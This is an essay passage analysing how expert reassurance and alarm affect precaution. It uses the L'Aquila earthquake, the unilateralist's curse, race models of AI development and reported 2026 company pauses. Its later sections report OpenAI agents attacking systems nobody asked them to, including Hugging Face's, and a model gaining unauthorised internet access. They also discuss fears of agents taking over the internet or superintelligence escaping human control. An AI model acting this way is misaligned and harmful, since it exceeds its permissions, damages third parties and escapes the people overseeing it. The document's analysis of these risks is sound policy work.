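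False alarms can also reduce precaution by prompting officials to reassure the public. Giuliani had made two false forecasts, according to an international review. Civil protection officials, worried about panic, forbade him to make public statements. Eos reports that a wiretap released during the trial implicated Bertolaso in calling the commission's meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. Boschi later said that this had been the meeting's purpose, and that the scientists hadn't understood it at the time.

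Fatalism is a different objection to raising the alarm. The benefit of a precaution is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the precaution would remove. Optimists think the risk is small, while fatalists think precautions would remove little of it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% and thinks safety research could halve it expects the research to reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 90% but thinks research could remove only a two-hundredth of it expects a reduction of 0.45 points. An expert who persuaded the first person to adopt the second person's views would make them much more frightened but slightly less willing to pay for research.

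This makes advice important. Vittorini complained that the authorities kept telling people to be calm without giving specific advice. Boschi wrote in 2009 that the meeting had not even minimally discussed what people should do. The seismologist John Mutter refused to sign a letter supporting the accused scientists, partly because nobody had reminded residents how to prepare. The experts could have said that a major earthquake was unlikely, that nobody could predict one, and that people in old buildings should still go outside after a strong shock. That would have been accurate without encouraging complacency or despair.

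Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey draws a similar lesson in Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. She thought the scientists' analysis was technically correct and their acquittal was right, but that scientists also have to take responsibility for how their information reaches the public.

### Changed opinions and changed actions

A message can change many opinions and few actions. Imagine 100 households in a city like L'Aquila, of which 80 hear a reassuring interview and 50 feel safer. Perhaps 30 of those 50 would have stayed in anyway. Of the other 20, perhaps five would have gone out and come back too early. The reassurance then changed 50 opinions but put only 15 households in greater danger. (These figures are invented, but the steps are the ones that the Italian courts had to check for each victim.)

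Experiments on messages about AI have the same problem. The talk at Harvard left its audience more worried, but we can't tell from that whether anyone later acted differently. Most people can do very little about AI risk except vote, give money or complain, so even a large change in their opinions affects precaution only if politicians or companies respond to it.

An experiment on the causal effect of expert optimism would have to randomly give people either reassuring or worried statements, then observe a choice that requires them to give something up. Ordinary participants might decide how much of their payment to give to safety research. Measuring how long AI developers spend checking a system before they approve it would be much harder but more informative, because a developer may skip checks that matter to everyone after lowering their risk estimate by one percentage point, while even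 a 20-point drop may not change what a member of the public does.

### Cases chosen for their outcome

The reassurances given before L'Aquila and Challenger are famous because disasters followed, so anyone who judges reassurance by these cases will greatly overestimate how often it ends in catastrophe. If a major earthquake follows only 2% of medium-sized shocks in a swarm, most officials who tell people not to worry will be right, and nobody will put them on trial.

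This selection is less of a problem for the claim that reassurance changes behaviour. Several hours before the earthquake, Cora's family decided to stay indoors, and they would have made the same decision if it had never come. But the selection does affect whose decisions we know about, because investigators had reason to ask why the dead had stayed indoors and much less reason to question people who stayed in and survived, or who heard the same interview and went outside anyway. If most people who heard the interview went out as usual, its effect was real but small.

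Researchers could have measured the effect better by asking every household in the city whether they went out on 30 March, whether they went out on 5 April, and whether they had heard De Bernardinis in between. People who heard his interview would have stopped going out at a much higher rate than those who missed it if reassurance explained the change, but at about the same rate if tiredness did.

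## What AI developers and governments do when experts disagree

A family in L'Aquila that ignored the official's reassurance could protect itself by going outside. If one company builds a dangerous AI, the people who saw the danger and the rival companies that held back will have no similar way to escape. The harm a developer's optimism can do therefore depends partly on how many others could build the same system and how dangerous they think it is.

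### The most optimistic party goes ahead

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, goes ahead, and changes the climate for everyone. They call this pattern the *unilateralist's curse*, and it can arise whenever several parties judge an action separately and any one of them can carry it out. Even if every party is unselfish and unbiased, the group will act too often, because a single party that overestimates the value of acting is enough to make it happen.

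Let V be the true value of the action, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each party's estimate equals V plus a random error, and a party acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that a given party wrongly goes ahead is:

p = 1 − F(−V)

The chance that at least one of N parties does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single party goes ahead 16% of the time. With five parties, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time, and with twenty, 97% of the time. In the next table, V is still −1 and only the spread of the estimates changes.

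| Standard deviation of the errors | One party goes ahead | At least one of five goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% |
| 2 | 31% | 84% |

These chances depend only on the ratio of V to the standard deviation, so halving the disagreement prevents as many mistakes as doubling the harm that the average party expects.

The average answer in a survey of AI researchers doesn't show this disagreement, and most of the researchers surveyed couldn't build an advanced system. If only five companies can build one, the most optimistic of them matters more than the typical researcher surveyed.

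The 58% figure depends on the parties making their errors independently. If five companies all rely on the same research and share its mistakes, the chance falls back to 16%. On the other hand, the model leaves out profit, which gives real companies another reason to go ahead.

Parties can also counter the curse. If the five follow a majority vote, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to 3%. Without a vote, each can require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as the errors do, each of four parties should act only if its estimate is above 1. A party that follows this rule treats being the most optimistic as a sign that it may have made a mistake. For this reason, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later post on LessWrong, disputes the common belief that the curse affects every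 kind of agent.

One party can also block an action that needs everyone's agreement. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. The mathematics is the same as when one party acts alone, but with the sign reversed. If a pause in AI development would have a true value of +1 but needs five companies to agree, there is a 58% chance that at least one will refuse. So a single optimistic company can both build a system that the others think is too dangerous and prevent a joint pause.

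At least once, worried scientists have jointly paused research before any disaster occurred. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

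The main objection to the argument also comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who acted against the opinion of their peers often did a great deal of good, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. History also can't include a case where someone acting against their peers caused human extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

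### Rivals who agree about the danger

The unilateralist's curse affects parties who want the same thing but disagree about the facts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models teams that agree about the danger from AI and compete to build it anyway.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' *enmity*, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

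Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the other teams' choices. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 2, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level from 100% to 99%, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. This half-point loss cancels the gain, so neither team benefits from cutting safety and both stay at 100%.

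More information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to cut precautions to catch up. If every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. The next table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to a maximum capability of 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
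|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

The information in question is about capabilities. Every team already knows exactly how dangerous its own shortcuts are, so an expert could tell them nothing new by warning them. Developers who all take the danger seriously can still face a 42% chance of disaster, because any developer that was careful alone would be at a disadvantage.

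Armstrong and colleagues don't consider teams that disagree about the danger, but one can extend their model to include them. In one case they model, two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose complete safety. If one team believes that skipping precautions is half as dangerous as it really is, and the other knows this, the optimistic team lowers its safety level to about 53%. Its better-informed rival lowers its own to about 84% to keep some chance of winning. The optimistic team wins 64% of the time, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 36%. If both teams make the same mistake, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

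Disagreement by itself adds little risk in this example. If each team underestimated the danger by a quarter, keeping their average error the same as before, the risk would be 33% instead of 36%. Every competitor's opinion affects the outcome of a race, whereas with the curse the most optimistic developer largely decides it. In both cases, the opinions of researchers who can neither build AI nor influence those who build it don't affect the risk.

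### Why OpenAI paused

In 2023 the median researcher already put the risk at 5%, and people were proposing a pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was not persuaded, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense then because AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training again in September after one of its models gained unauthorised access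 to the internet.

The timing suggests that the incidents caused both pauses and that expert opinion alone had not been enough to cause them. A company whose product breaks into another company's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, even if its leaders think extinction is impossible.

Expert opinion could still have affected how seriously people took the incidents. Amodei concedes that the July attack is easy to dismiss, but he considers it a warning because he thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, equally prone to ignoring its instructions, could take over the entire internet. Someone sure that AI is harmless would probably have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure and fixed it without slowing anything down. The pauses may therefore have required both an incident and people who were already worried.

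In July, employees of AI companies had also published a letter that, according to Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, called for preparations for a *possible* slowdown, not an immediate one. Zvi adds that many people became far more alarmed as they learned more about the attack on Hugging Face. The letter and the news of the attack came so close together that we can't tell what the letter would have achieved alone. The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, since the company's leaders knew that some employees in their industry would welcome one.

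### Anthropic's delay

A pause that followed no incident would be better evidence that worry can change what a company does. Amodei announced what looks like one on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a system learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted better security and alignment first, and no incident at Anthropic had prompted the decision.

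But Amodei had written in September that every leading AI company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, so Anthropic's delay may have been partly a response to OpenAI's incident.

Anthropic also had an ordinary business reason for the delay. In its share prospectus, the company described the delay as a way to better protect its models from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Stolen models could be dangerous, but a company would want to protect such expensive property even if it saw no existential risk.

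The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* suggests that Anthropic may have announced the delay for publicity. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, although the prospectus had mentioned the delay in October. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

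Publicity can't be the whole explanation, since the prospectus listed safety measures as a risk to investors because they could slow the company relative to its competitors. Amodei's stated worry probably affected the decision, because he runs the company and had argued for slowing down two months earlier. His worry is more directly linked to company policy than any survey of researchers is.

The effect may still have been small. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that measures how much ground Anthropic gave up rather than how much safer the delay made anyone. Nobody has shown that a six-week delay has an effect comparable to that of the strong precautions in the worked model. The race model gives a reason for doubt, because only the winner's safety level matters in it. A company that delays alone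 makes the world safer if it still wins or if its rivals follow, but not if a less careful company overtakes it.

At the same time, Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait much longer, 60 to 90 days according to techtrenches.dev.

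### Pausing together

Several hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They thought even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it was too far beyond human understanding. They also wanted developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each new level of capability.

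NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies followed similar standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI argued for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. This is the problem in the race model, where teams that know the danger cut their precautions because they expect others to.

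OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which OpenAI considers the closest thing to an IQ score for models. This could backfire, because in the race model the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 42% if two fierce rivals learn each other's capabilities. But the model doesn't include agreements, and companies can't enforce a limit on capability unless they can measure it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Publishing the scores is therefore more likely to help if a binding limit follows.

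A joint limit needs everyone's consent, so any one participant can block it. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, which gave the least worried company a veto. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi similarly concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but thought other parts of its plan to slow down had to cover the whole industry. Anthropic's later delay and 14-day rule went somewhat further.

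Competition law is another obstacle. If companies agree to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article from a Ukrainian outlet. The microbiologists of 1974 adopted a moratorium by consensus, but AI companies may need a government to permit or impose one.

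### The response in Washington

UA.News reports that President Trump was sceptical of Amodei's September call to slow down, even though Altman and Elon Musk supported it. Amodei, Altman and Musk all run companies that would have to slow down.

His scepticism doesn't show that other experts had reassured him. A president who believed that AI carried a 10% risk of extinction might still refuse to hold back American companies if he expected China to keep developing it. Amodei himself rejects a complete halt partly for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he insists that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

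Officials may also discount warnings from people who could profit from them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation because companies that capture their regulators usually do it slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public. Reassurances are open to the same suspicion. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

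The government did take some less demanding precautions. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also notes that an accord it issued recommended steps like the one Anthropic had already taken, giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The accord followed his September essay, which may have influenced it. But it also followed the attack on Hugging Face, and a president can easily support the use of evaluators because it doesn't require any company to stop training.

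American states have done more than Congress to regulate AI so far, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions as the balance of power in Washington is about to change. A new majority could pass stricter laws even if no expert has changed their mind, so legislation is an imperfect measure of how much politicians listen to experts.

### Companies founded by worried people

In the worked model, expert worry raises the risk if it leads developers to race, and Anthropic's history may be an example. Amodei joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would help cure diseases, and by 2016 he was working on its risks. He writes that his view of those risks led to the founding of Anthropic, which was meant to build AI carefully and give other companies a reason to do the same. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the founders'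 letter in the prospectus, which gives a similar account.

Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus while seeking money to build more advanced systems. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

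In the race model, with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance rises from zero to 33%. Someone who founds an AI company because they fear AI may therefore increase the danger, even if they have judged the danger correctly.

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He thinks a leading company can do more to make its rivals careful, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic has made AI less risky than it would otherwise have been. As evidence, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this.

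Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI then made the same promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks both promises were excellent but says neither company has given evaluators the full access it described. He also argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its race towards superintelligence as well as its safety practices, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

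Whether Anthropic has raised or lowered the risk depends on what would have happened without it. Its founders might have stayed at other companies and made those more capable, more careful, or both. Nobody can observe that alternative, and Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his company was worth founding. Still, anyone who hears that a talented researcher has become frightened of AI should want to know whether that person plans to slow the work down, regulate it or start a competitor.

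The decision to continue developing AI also depends on optimism. Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". If he means this, his optimism helps keep a leading AI company developing AI. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. If several companies followed the same rule, each relying on its own judgement, AI development would continue until the most optimistic of them lost confidence.
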